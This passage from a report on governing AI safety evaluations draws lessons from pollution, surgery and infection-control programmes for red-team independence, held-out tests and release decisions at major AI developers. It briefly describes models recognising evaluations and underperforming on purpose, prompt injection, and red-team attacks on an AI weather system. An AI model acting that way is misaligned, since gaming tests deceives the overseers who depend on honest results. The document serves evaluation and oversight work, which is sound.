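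This is good evidence that making firms plan can change what they do. It is weaker evidence for local freedom, because the comparison plants had no planning rule. A state that told every plant exactly which process to change might have achieved better or worse results. The plants also had more freedom than a bounded requirement gives, since they set their own goals as well as their methods.

Other factors could explain part of the difference. States that chose to adopt these laws may have had more public concern about pollution or stricter inspectors. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* finds that a federal law, the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, also had a significant effect. That law applied in every state, so it would produce a difference between states only if plants in some states responded more strongly.

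The measurements also depend on honest reporting. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, closer monitoring could raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. Similarly, if a developer's teams devised their own tests and then reported fewer failures, the developer would have difficulty telling whether the safeguards had improved or the teams had changed what they counted.

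### Surgical checklists, mandatory and voluntary

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a checklist for surgical teams, which includes a pause to confirm the patient and operation. According to *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany*, the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced it. *Surgical checklists*, which describes a 19-item version, puts the reduction in complications at 36%, but adds that hospitals have sometimes implemented the checklist poorly.

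Ontario, Canada, then pressed all its hospitals to use a checklist, and from 2010 required them to report publicly how often they used it. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared 109,341 patients treated before hospitals introduced the checklist with 106,360 treated after. Their study was the largest of the 13 reviewed in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

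Ontario's study was large enough that it would easily have detected a benefit like the one in the first eight hospitals. If the checklist had cut deaths by the same proportion in Ontario, the death rate would have fallen to about 0.38%, with roughly 400 deaths in the second group instead of nearly 700. Smaller studies have also had mixed results. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 of them, includes a British study of 965 orthopaedic procedures in which the death rate went from 1.9% to 1.6%, again a difference small enough to be due to chance.

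A voluntary programme in South Carolina helped hospitals introduce the checklist and let them tailor it to their own operating theatres. Haynes and colleagues reported the results in *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017). In the 14 hospitals that completed the programme, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013. In the state's other 44 hospitals, it rose from 3.50% to 3.71%.

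Factors other than local freedom may explain the different results. The South Carolina hospitals volunteered and then finished a demanding programme, so they probably had managers who cared about safety and could get things done. Death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before the programme, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The programme also gave hospitals much more help and time than the mandate did. Urbach and colleagues looked at only the three months before and after each hospital started, which may have been too short a time for surgical teams to change how they worked together.

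The two studies therefore differ in who took part, how much support they got, how long the researchers waited and how much freedom the hospitals had. Together they still suggest that making people complete a form is a poor way to improve safety. A developer that required every team to submit a red-teaming checklist could probably get close to full compliance within a month, but might find no more faults than before.

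### The Michigan infection programme and its English successor

Doctors use central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, to give drugs and monitor very ill patients. The lines can cause dangerous bloodstream infections. More than 100 intensive care units in Michigan joined the Keystone programme, which promoted five precautions, such as washing hands and removing lines that patients no longer need. Infection rates fell sharply, and a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the background trend.

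England launched its own version, called Matching Michigan, in 2009. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of which were in the programme. They also compared the two programmes:

| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Infections per 1,000 days of central line use, at the start | 7.7 | 3.7 in the first group of units to join |
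| Infections per 1,000 days of central line use, at the end | 1.4 | 1.48 |
| Who counted infections | Organisers asked for counts by infection control staff independent of the unit | Each unit chose its own method, with detailed guidance |
| Contact among units | Statewide workshops every six months and continuous teleconferences | Two training events for each group, then poorly attended online sessions |
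| How new the practices were | New to the units as a checklist | Official policy since 2007 |
| Who led it | A university and the state hospital association | A government agency |

England's infection rate fell by 60%, to nearly Michigan's level, but the programme probably didn't cause most of the fall. English units joined in four groups at different times, and those still waiting were improving just as fast as those already taking part. Each new group started with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached. Infections that patients picked up outside intensive care, which the programme didn't cover, were also falling at the same rate.

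Staff thought the programme had transformed their work in only one of the 17 units. In five units, they said it had boosted what they were already doing, and in the other eleven they saw little effect. Many staff in those eleven units believed they had already solved the problem, and a few resented the programme. In one unit, someone had crossed out "Matching Michigan" on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan".

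The transformed unit shows that people can feel they own a procedure without having written it. A young consultant led the effort there after data on the unit's infection rate shocked the staff. He and his colleagues used the programme's checklist and had nurses watch them insert lines, so that junior doctors could see that the rules applied to everyone. Staff said this was the first programme to come from the unit instead of from outside, even though a government agency had supplied its contents. A developer may win the same commitment by letting a team see for itself that it has a problem, without asking it to invent a new test.

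England gave units more freedom than Michigan did over how to count infections, and this seems to have caused trouble. Some units dismissed high rates as bad data. Others took low rates as proof that they didn't need to change, even when they hadn't collected the data accurately enough to know. But freedom over measurement was only one of many differences between the programmes, so nobody can say how much it mattered.

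Variation among the English units also did little to help them learn from one another. Apart from the training events, they had hardly any contact, and most staff thought that what they did was normal everywhere. Only eight of the 17 participating units realised that staff should use the checklist while inserting a line instead of filling it in afterwards, and the rest had little chance to find out.

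Dixon-Woods and colleagues do give one strong reason for allowing some freedom. Units arrived at much the same good practice by several routes, including some unrelated to the programme. An AI developer could apply this by requiring the few steps that everyone agrees are necessary, such as testing dangerous capabilities on a version of the model with its refusals removed. Each team could then decide how to make sure those steps happen for every model.

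### When early adaptation does harm

Michigan's organisers had a practice that worked, and England changed several parts of it at once. Gabriel Szulanski and Robert Jensen studied the risks of such changes in *Presumptive Adaptation and the Effectiveness of Knowledge Transfer* (2006), which examines Mail Boxes Etc., an American chain of franchised shops expanding into Israel. Its local partners first changed the business to suit what they thought the Israeli market needed, and the network stopped growing. It grew quickly after they went back to following the American original closely.

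One argument for copying a successful practice before adapting it to local conditions is that the people who run it often don't know which parts matter. If newcomers change five things before they have it working, and it fails, they can't tell which change caused the failure. If they copy it first, they have a working version to return to when a change makes things worse.

The study covers one company in one country. The partners also had more experience by the time they returned to the original, which may explain some of the improvement. Opening shops is also different from testing AI models, because adversaries in a safety evaluation look for ways around whatever worked last time.

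Even so, the reasoning applies when a developer has a test with a good record. Suppose one team has a biology test on which expert biologists score well and novices score badly. A second team changes the questions, tools and scoring all at once, and its model gets a low score. That could mean the model is safe or that the changes broke the test. The team would learn more by first running the original test on an older model with a known score, to check that it gets the same result, and then changing one part at a time.

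Many kinds of red teaming have no proven method for teams to copy, as the lack of agreement described in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* shows. If a company required every team to use the same unproven method, they could all miss the same faults. Local freedom therefore makes most sense while nobody knows which methods work. Once a method has repeatedly found faults that other methods miss, teams should use it by default and explain any departures.

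### Turning variation into shared learning

A company can learn from its teams' different procedures only if it can compare their results, which requires **common outcome measures**. After Matching Michigan, England set up a collaboration in 2011 to create a standard national system for tracking infections, because critical care units had varied so much in how they detected, diagnosed and reported them, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*. With a standard count, units can try different ways of preventing infections and still see which work better.

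A developer needs one measure for comparing products and another for comparing evaluation methods. A small common test can show whether one product's safeguard is weaker than another's. To compare methods, each team could apply its own to the same model with planted faults, then record how many faults it found and how many expert hours it took. Without the hours, a method that finds twelve faults in two months could look better than one that finds eleven in a week.

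When a developer compares many methods, one may also come out ahead by luck. Suppose ten teams each search for 20 planted faults, and every team's method has an even chance of finding each one. The chance that at least one team will find 14 or more is about 45%, even though no method is better than the others. Before other teams adopt the apparent winner, the developer should test it again on a new set of faults.

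The same thing happens when people divide one set of results into many parts. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* lists a study of 6,935 US surgical patients by Tillman and colleagues, who reported that infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5% once surgical teams were trained and started using a checklist. But infections after heart surgery rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, and the death rate hardly changed. Only the colorectal result was statistically significant. If the researchers had looked at just one kind of operation, they could have concluded that the checklist was very effective or that it was dangerous.

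Teams also need a shared record of failures, because reports on finished models usually describe what the evaluators found and not what they missed. If a customer discovers a way past a safeguard two weeks after release, the team should record which tests the safeguard had passed, why those tests didn't include the attack, and what would have caught it. Other teams can then check whether their own methods have the same gap.

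English hospitals have built a very large record of this kind. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* counts 66,931 incidents reported by acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 reports in 2013 alone. The number rose because more hospitals were using the reporting system and staff were reporting more, not because hospitals had become many times more dangerous. For the same reason, an AI developer shouldn't rank its teams by the number of failures they record. Such a ranking would also discourage reporting, because the easiest way for a team to improve its position would be to stop recording failures.

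The details people include also affect what others can learn. More than 99% of the English reports had a written description of what happened, but only 63% gave the patient's age, so anyone looking for problems that mainly affect older patients would have had incomplete data. A developer could require a few facts in every entry, such as the model version, the test method and how the failure was found, and leave the rest to a written account. Someone also has to read the entries and look for patterns, which takes more time as the record grows.

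A record of successful attacks could help an outsider who stole it, and it might also reveal the contents of a held-out test to the model team. The developer can keep the exact prompts in a restricted file and give all evaluators a general description, for example that a safeguard failed when the attacker split a request across several conversations. That is enough for most teams to know what to try.

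Staff rotation can spread knowledge that is hard to write down. An experienced red teamer may recognise from a model's hesitant answer that it is worth asking again, but struggle to turn this into a procedure. If she spends a month testing another evaluation team's product, that team can watch how she works, and she may find that some of her methods only worked on her old product. Moving people between evaluation teams also avoids the conflict of interest that arises when evaluators hope for a job on the model team.

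None of the studies described here measured the effect of rotation, so the case for it is indirect. The English units that rarely met didn't know how unusual their habits were. But unplanned movement can destroy knowledge. An intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues had three different bosses in three months and couldn't find out what the company had already tried. A developer should therefore move a few people at a time, for a fixed period, and leave enough experienced staff behind to keep each team's tests running.

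Lessons from the teams will have little lasting effect unless the central staff regularly revise the central rule. Every six months or so, they could review the comparisons and the record of failures with people from several teams. If three teams each find that safeguards fail more often in speech than in writing, the central staff should add speech to the agreed mix of attempts. If a method has beaten the others on two separate sets of planted faults, they could make it the recommended starting point.

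They should be slower to make it compulsory. If every revision makes the best recent method a requirement, within a few years the teams will be following a prescribed procedure again, and nobody will be trying anything else. A recommended method may spread almost as well, because people in the study by Deng and colleagues readily copied the examples in front of them. The central staff could also ask one or two teams to keep using a different method, so the company can compare it with the recommended one when attackers change their approach.

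Revising a rule makes trends harder to see, because a safeguard may fail more often under the new rule only because the test is harder. Evaluators can estimate the effect of the change by testing one model under both rules. If its safeguard fails on 0.6% of attempts under the old rule and 1.4% under the new one, the company knows roughly how much of the next model's result comes from the change in the test.

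## Working with the model team during an assessment

Evaluators can't test a new model without help from the people who built it. The model team has the unfinished versions, knows what went into the training data and can explain why the model behaves oddly. A developer can require the model team to provide all of this without giving it control over the tests. It is easiest to agree on the division before anyone has seen a result:

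| Step | What the model team must supply | What it must not control |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope | Planned uses, new abilities, weak spots it already knows about | Which risks the evaluators test, and the pass mark |
| Obtain the model and computing | The version due for release, a version with refusals removed, notes on training | How long testing lasts, and the evaluators' share of the processors |
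| Choose the testers | Engineers who can explain the system | Who attacks the model |
| Run the tests | Quick help when software breaks | Held-out questions, scoring and reruns |
| Share the results | Explanations of surprising results | The wording of the report, and who receives it |
| Retest after fixes | The repaired model and a list of every change | Which tests the evaluators repeat |

### Agreeing the scope

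In *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), Google DeepMind describes finding risks to test by predicting harms and by watching for real incidents involving AI systems already in use. It recommends that the people making predictions understand both what is technically new about a system and how the system could lead to harm in society. The model team can help with the technical side. For example, if its engineers mention that the new model remembers earlier conversations, the evaluators can test whether someone could get a dangerous request answered by spreading it over a week of conversations.

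The model team benefits from a narrow scope, and testing the model by itself is the narrowest option. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that held a workshop on AI testing, most red-teaming exercises test a model in isolation. But an app built on that model may exchange data with a search engine or a weather service, and testing the model alone won't reveal faults in those exchanges. The evaluators should therefore ask for a list of the tools and data sources the released product will use, and name in their report any they can't test.

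*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends starting red-teaming before the model exists, when the red team can still ask whether the project needs AI. It also suggests that everyone involved write down what the system must never do. The evaluators and the model team will find it easier to agree on this list before either has results to defend.

Some evaluators need little further contact once they have agreed the scope. *Lessons from External Review of a Frontier AI Safety Case* describes how outsiders reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The company clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers were assessing a written argument, so they needed less help than someone testing an unfinished model would. But any evaluation team should have these two conversations, because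 it needs to know exactly what the developer is claiming, and the model team should be able to correct factual mistakes.

### Model versions, computing and time

The model team often continues training the model while evaluators test it, so the evaluators can end up testing a version that no customer will use. Every version should have a label that appears in the test records, and the model team should report any later change. The evaluators can then decide whether the change is big enough to require new tests.

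The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers what evaluation teams need:

- **Skill.** The team should combine technical AI expertise with knowledge of the risk it is testing. The code's examples of suitable backgrounds include a relevant doctorate and three years of relevant work.
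- **Access.** Evaluators should get the access and information that their method requires, which can include the model's internal activity and the results of earlier tests.
- **Time.** They need long enough to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives at least 20 working days as an example of what may be adequate for most risks and methods.
- **Computing.** The budget should allow for long tests and repeated runs, with engineers available to find software faults that could distort the results.

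METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, treats qualified evaluation teams and adequate evaluation resources as separate topics. A developer should check them separately too, because a team can have excellent biologists and still lack the processors it needs to run its evaluations.

If a developer gives its evaluators 20 days, but they spend the first eight waiting for a version of the model with refusals removed and lose another three to server outages, they have only nine days to test. A stricter internal rule would count only the time when evaluators have access to a working copy of a nearly final model.

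Published testing periods are often too vague to compare with the code's figure. The outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 had a February version of the model for "a number of weeks", and they could turn its safety filters down or off. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, describes the kinds of tests but not their length.

The release schedule gives a better idea of the pressure on evaluators. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the Gemini 3.6 Flash card July 21, 2026, the Gemini 3.7 Flash card August 13 and the Gemini 3.8 Flash card September 2. The gaps are 17 and 14 working days. A team that tested each model for the 20 working days before its card's date would have had to start on Gemini 3.8 Flash about six working days before finishing Gemini 3.7 Flash.

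Google didn't necessarily rush the tests. It may have started them earlier or assigned different people to each model, and a modest update may need fewer new tests. But a developer that releases models this often needs enough evaluators and processors to run at least two assessments at once.

### Choosing the testers

A company's choice of testers reflects which harms it expects to matter. CSET warns that an exercise can go wrong if the testers' expertise doesn't match its goals, or if they poorly represent the ordinary users or skilled attackers they are standing in for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of language, culture, history, law and ethics, and that most testing is in English. A team of only company engineers might therefore miss a threat written in Tagalog slang, even if they are skilled at attacking models.

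The model team can suggest testers, but it shouldn't be able to veto anyone. It will tend to recommend people who already understand the system, because they ask fewer basic questions. Such testers are useful, but so are people who know nothing about the model's training and will try things an insider would expect to fail.

The timing of briefings also matters. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case each read it independently and noted their concerns before they analysed it as a group. An evaluation team could similarly ask its testers to write down their planned attacks before the engineers explain the defences, then add to the list afterwards. The testers would still benefit from the engineers' knowledge, but they would have formed some of their ideas without it.

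### Google DeepMind's assurance evaluations

Google DeepMind used separate development and assurance evaluations for its first Gemini models, according to their technical report. Development evaluations were for "hill-climbing", or repeatedly adjusting a model to raise its score. The Gemini team designed these tests itself or used academic benchmarks. A group outside model development ran the assurance evaluations for governance and review, usually at the end of a training run or another milestone. These covered Gemini's content policies and dangerous capabilities.

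The assurance tests used "strictly held-out" data, and only high-level insights went back into training. In an invented example, the model team tests a new model every night on 500 prompts about self-harm, while the assurance group has a different 500. At the start, the model gives a harmful answer to about 12% of each set. By the end of training, the failure rate is 3% on the model team's prompts but 9% on the assurance group's. Without sharing its prompts, the assurance group then reports that the model still fails too often when the user writes like a teenager. With only the model team's test, the developer would have underestimated the remaining failures by a factor of three.

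Google recommends the same division in its guidance for other developers, but calls the assurance data "strictly managed" instead of "strictly held-out". This wording is looser, since a company could manage its data strictly and still let some of the model team see it.

In April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had carried out both kinds of evaluation before releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the company had released the model without a model card, so outsiders had been told which kinds of tests were run before they could read about the results.

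Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists development evaluations, automated red teaming, ethics and safety reviews, and human red teaming by specialists "who sit outside of the model development team". The card doesn't use the term "assurance evaluations", but the specialists give the model team only high-level findings, so part of the earlier arrangement survived. The card doesn't mention held-out data or who ran the separate tests for severe risks.

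The card is also much more precise about the tests that the model team could tune for. It gives figures for automated development evaluations, including a 10.4% improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro in text safety and a 3.1% decline for answers about images. Google DeepMind reviewed the flagged answers by hand and attributed the losses mostly to false alarms or minor problems. The card reports the outside specialists' results in words, such as "no egregious concerns". Readers who judge a developer by its published scores therefore need to know who could see the tests before the model was evaluated.

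Google DeepMind has kept much the same approach since. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* card, from February 2026, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its method. The company released Gemini 4 Argon that autumn. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi summarises that model's card as describing the usual mix of evaluations, human and automated red teaming, and reviews. According to the card, the red-team results "satisfied required launch thresholds".

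Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Held-out questions can't solve this problem, because a model may recognise a test even if it has never seen the questions, and behave differently from how it would with a customer. thezvi writes that Argon is much more aware of evaluations than earlier models and that the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. The model team can help by telling evaluators what real requests look like, so that their prompts are harder to recognise as a test.

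Evaluators can also leak a held-out test by running it. They normally have to send the questions to the developer's servers, which may store them in logs that engineers can read. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model of this class, with partners including Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The method uses cryptography to keep Google from seeing the questions and the evaluators from seeing the model's parameters. The trial covers a Flash Lite model, one of Google's smaller models. An internal team can get part of this protection more simply by running its tests on servers whose logs the model team can't open.

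### Sharing results without spoiling the test

Engineers usually want to see the exact prompts that made the model fail. Suppose the evaluators have 400 held-out prompts, and the model fails on 20% of them. They choose half the prompts at random, give the engineers every failure from that half and keep the other half secret. After the engineers train the model on those failures, the evaluators repeat the test, and the model fails on 2% of the disclosed half and 14% of the secret half.

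If the evaluators had shared all their prompts with the model team, they would probably have reported that the failure rate had fallen from 20% to about 2%. The half they kept secret gives a better estimate, 14%. The repair helped a little with new prompts, but most of the apparent gain came from the model learning to handle the prompts it had been trained on.

Even if the evaluators return only an overall score, a model team that can request scores often may pick a version that did well by chance. Suppose the team submits 20 versions of a model, all with a true failure rate of 10%, and each is scored on 200 prompts. If chance affects each score independently, the best-scoring version will fail on only about 6% of the prompts, although it is no safer than the others. The effect is smaller for closely related versions, which tend to fail on the same prompts. The evaluators should still limit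 how many versions they score, and use a fresh set of prompts for the result that informs the release decision.

Keeping the prompts secret also has drawbacks. An engineer who hears only that the model "fails too often with young users" has to guess what went wrong. She might make it refuse every question about self-harm from anyone who sounds young, including a teenager who wants to help a friend. Google DeepMind tracks unjustified refusals alongside its safety scores, which would help expose this kind of overcorrection, but it would be better if she understood the fault before trying to fix it.

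The evaluators can often solve this by describing the pattern and writing a few new examples of it. In the self-harm case, they could explain that the model becomes less careful after several friendly messages about school, and supply five conversations that aren't in the test. This takes extra work, and the engineers may still train the model too narrowly on the examples, but the held-out test remains usable.

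Some findings are too serious to describe only in general terms. If a held-out question gets the model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the engineers need the whole conversation that day, even though it reveals the question. The evaluators can write another question, and they should mark the old one as disclosed so that nobody later counts a good answer to it as evidence of safety.

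### Retesting after fixes

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organisations track each problem, rank it by risk, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused new problems. It argues that red teaming becomes a performance without these steps. The model team should list everything it changed, because retraining a model to fix one fault may also alter how it handles unrelated requests.

In a retest, the evaluators should replay the original attack and also try variations on it, held-out prompts about the same harm and a selection of ordinary requests. For example, if the model gave dangerous advice when a user claimed to be a nurse, they could pose as a pharmacist, a worried parent and a nurse writing in Polish. They should also check that a real nurse can still get a useful answer.

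CSET suggests measuring how much a tester has to change a prompt before it works on the new version of a model, using edit distance, which counts the differences between two pieces of text. If changing three words makes an old attack work again, the repair was probably shallow. But a tester might need a week to discover which three words to change, so the time spent is worth recording as well.

Tests become less informative as models improve, even if nobody leaks the answers. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the first version of Google DeepMind's cybersecurity test, which left little room to measure a better model. It solved none of the second version's 13 challenges from start to finish. The second version can therefore measure much stronger models, but it may not distinguish between two models that both score zero. An evaluation team should have a harder test ready before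 the current one stops being informative.

### Pressure on red teams in China

Even with good rules, a company may not welcome a red team that finds something expensive to fix. Ren and colleagues describe how this happens, based on 17 interviews in China. Five interviewees were red teamers inside technology companies, and three were engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job. Two worked for outside red-teaming firms, and five were university researchers. The others were a product manager and an outside expert whom the government invited to test a chatbot.

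Ren and colleagues use the term "organisational resistance" for a company's refusal to make the changes that a red team's findings call for. They trace it partly to timing. In eleven cases, red teaming began only after the company had built the software, and in four it came just before release, when any serious finding would mean costly changes. One tester at an outside firm recalled that by the fifth day, his boss was hinting that they should let the people defending the system (the "blue team") win.

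Another tester and his colleagues got an AI weather-forecasting system to produce fake disaster reports, which the project's leaders thought might be useful for social media promotion. Later, the team broke into the system and paused its sensors. The leaders eventually became furious and ordered the team to halt the attacks. The defenders could not repair the underlying fault. In effect, the leaders narrowed the scope of the test after seeing the results, which an agreement made at the start should prevent.

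"Organisational inertia" means that testers find little because their working arrangements discourage them from looking hard. One interviewee said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for faults suggested by that training, and so become less creative. This is an AI example of the risk that IEEE described for checkers who share the developers' assumptions. The interviewee was a university researcher, so he may not have been describing a team he worked in. Another interviewee's manager told testers not to reuse attacks published online because the engineers would have fixed those already. This saves time only if someone has checked that the engineers fixed them.

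Ren and colleagues use "organisational mediocracy" to mean that a company removes the worst harms but does only enough to satisfy regulators. The outside expert on the government chatbot used a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms to write prompts that tested whether the model would repeat them. An e-commerce employee said that her company wouldn't be the least compliant in the industry, but would "aim to be the second least". A model could meet either standard and still cause harms that no regulator had listed.

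The red teams were often weak compared with the people whose work they were testing. On one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Most companies gave testers no formal psychological support, though some testers spent their days looking at violent or pornographic material. At one company, managers gradually moved the work on AI-generated pornography to women because men had complained or left. A developer that wants experienced testers to stay should offer them counselling and share this work among them.

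Ren and colleagues recruited people through social and professional networks, then asked them to suggest others, so participants may have known one another and had similar complaints. Only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The first two interviews helped to refine the questions, which is probably why several of the study's figures cover 15 people instead of 17. The interviewees worked on products ranging from a social media platform to a fashion app, and the study doesn't show that any of them tested the most advanced models. It also includes no accounts from the managers and engineers they criticised. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occur, but not of how common they are at leading AI developers.

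To reduce resistance, Ren and colleagues recommend starting red teaming early, while the design is still easy to change. But testers who join early have more time to absorb the engineers' assumptions, so the developer also needs testers who haven't worked on that model.

### Testing with the developer's own models

In Ren and colleagues' main round of interviews, 11 of the 15 people had high hopes for automated red-teaming tools but didn't rely on the ones available. Some described those tools as inaccurate or poorly suited to their needs. The tools have improved since, as Anthropic's automated attacks on its biological weapons filters showed in October 2026.

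An AI tester's clearest advantage is coverage. Suppose the evaluators want to test 30 dangerous topics in 20 languages, with ten ways of disguising each request, for a total of 6,000 combinations. Ten people each writing 40 attempts a day would need 15 working days to try every combination once, while a language model could write them all in hours. It could also repeat the whole set on every new version of the model being tested, which would help show whether a fix had caused a problem elsewhere.

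To test the AI agent in its Chrome browser, Google starts with attacks written by security researchers and has language models expand on them. It is also introducing "buddy agents", which monitor another agent during a test and check whether it follows the rules. Someone testing a shopping agent by hand might notice that it bought the wrong item but miss that it opened the user's email while shopping.

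An AI tester may have the same blind spots as the model it is testing if the developer trained both on similar data and with similar methods. If neither has seen much slang from a particular region, the tester is unlikely to write an attack in it, and the model being tested may not recognise one. An AI tester trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse to write the most dangerous attacks. The test would then record few successful attacks even if the model was vulnerable to the ones the tester refused to write.

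Shared training can also affect scoring. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are dangerous. In 20 of these, the danger comes from a laboratory step that the model wrongly learned to treat as harmless. A scorer with the same training makes the same mistake, so it flags 30 answers and passes the other 970. Running it ten more times would probably repeat the error. A human expert who checked 100 of the 970 at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

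Some developers also train their models against automated attackers. Appen, a company that sells human red teaming and evaluation, reviewed OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red. It found strong evidence that GPT-Red can generate useful training data against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. It also found strong evidence that the benefits carry over to systems held back from training. But Appen argues that wider claims require held-out attacks, and evaluators that developers haven't trained against the same reward model, the scoring system used in training. Appen would gain business if developers followed this advice, but the reasoning is sound, because an attacker and defender that learn from the same scoring system aren't rewarded for discovering harms that the system misses.

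Another developer's model would have been trained somewhat differently, although many models learn from the same public text. Sending it dangerous material could also create a security problem. Evaluators can also add attacks written by people who haven't seen the automated system's output, and record which faults only those people found. If there continue to be many such faults in one subject, such as chemistry, evaluators should keep human chemists on the test, however well the AI tester does in other subjects.

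Using the developer's own AI system for testing models also reduces the evaluators' technical independence, because the model team may have built it. The evaluators should choose the version and not change it during an assessment. Before relying on it, they should run it on an older model with known faults and see which of those faults it misses.

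## Reporting findings and deciding on release

After testing, the evaluation team reports its findings, and someone else usually decides how to act on them. Evaluators who find a serious fault may learn only then that they can recommend a delay but not order one. A developer should therefore decide, before testing starts, what each person involved has the authority to do about a bad result.

### Who can stop a release

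Suppose evaluators find, three days before a planned release, that a new model can break into well-defended computer systems. Someone with the power to advise can recommend against the release, but the person in charge can go ahead anyway. Someone with the power to delay can stop the release for a limited time, perhaps ten days, while the evaluators repeat the test. A veto stops it until its holder agrees. A right of appeal lets someone ask the board to overrule the executive who made the decision.

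An appeal to the directors is of little use if the release goes ahead before they decide. A company that allows appeals should therefore delay the release automatically for a short time when someone makes one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets out these powers. Evaluators' results go into a Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report covers the planned protections, the remaining risk and any known gaps in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group reads both reports and can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

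The group advises on release, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. The group does have the last word on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

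This arrangement makes one person accountable and prevents a divided committee from delaying a release indefinitely. But the executive who accepts the risk is also responsible for the company's growth and chooses the advisers.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by leadership. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board, can require changes, including a halt to a release, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, points out that the company hasn't published the contract containing the committee's approval right.

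Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said nobody had pushed back. The models and the reasons aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee stepped in over serious dangers or incomplete documentation. The framework's appendix on decision-making gives evaluators no right to take a dispute to the committee, so it has to hear about disputes some other way.

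Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees how the company applies its safety policy. Under the October 2024 version, the officer and the chief executive together made the final decision about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and shared it with the board before going ahead. Anthropic has since changed the policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training if models became too capable for the company to control. The officer's powers may also have changed, so they are worth checking against the current text.

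One of Anthropic's published goals also let the officer temporarily approve internal use of a new model before the audit of its behaviour was complete, and Anthropic expected that the officer "usually will" do so. The company then had to finish the audit and seek a second approval within "a reasonable period of time". Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, 2026, and it is unclear whether the officer still has this power. A developer copying the rule should replace the "reasonable period" with a number of days, because a model can do damage even if it is only used internally.

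**Google DeepMind** leaves release decisions to its Launch Review forum. It is unclear whether evaluators can delay or appeal those decisions.

| | Who advises | Who can delay | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The board's safety committee; the advisory group can ask for more tests, but leadership need not wait | The chief executive or a designated person | The board, and its safety committee on safety matters |
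| Anthropic (2024 policy) | Internal and external experts | Unclear | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear; the board hears the decision before the company goes ahead |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Futures Council, on long-term risks | Unclear | Launch Review forum | Unclear |

### Four successes in fifty trials

The rules matter most when a result is ambiguous. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model that succeeds at a difficult hacking task more than 5% of the time. If a model succeeds in four of 50 trials, the best estimate of its success rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 19%.

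The head of the model team says that the test hasn't shown the rate to be above 5%. This is true, since a model with a rate of exactly 5% would succeed at least four times in about 24% of such tests. The evaluation lead says that the test hasn't shown the rate to be below 5%, which is also true. Whether the company can release the model without extra safeguards depends on which of them has to prove their case:

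| Rule, using 95% confidence where someone must prove a case | Decision after 4 successes | Number of successes in 50 that would allow release |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators must show that the rate is above 5% to stop the release | Release | 0 to 5 |
| The best estimate must be no higher than 5% | Hold | 0 to 2 |
| The model team must show that the rate is below 5% | Hold | None |

If the evaluators have to prove danger, 50 trials are too few to reliably catch a model with a true success rate of 8%, which will still pass about 79% of the time. Requiring the model team to prove safety means that even a model that never succeeds in 50 trials can't pass, because the upper bound on its success rate is about 5.8%. Getting that bound under 5% takes at least 59 trials with no successes. A company that puts the burden on the model team therefore needs to run a longer test, or its staff will learn that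 no model can pass and start looking for exceptions.

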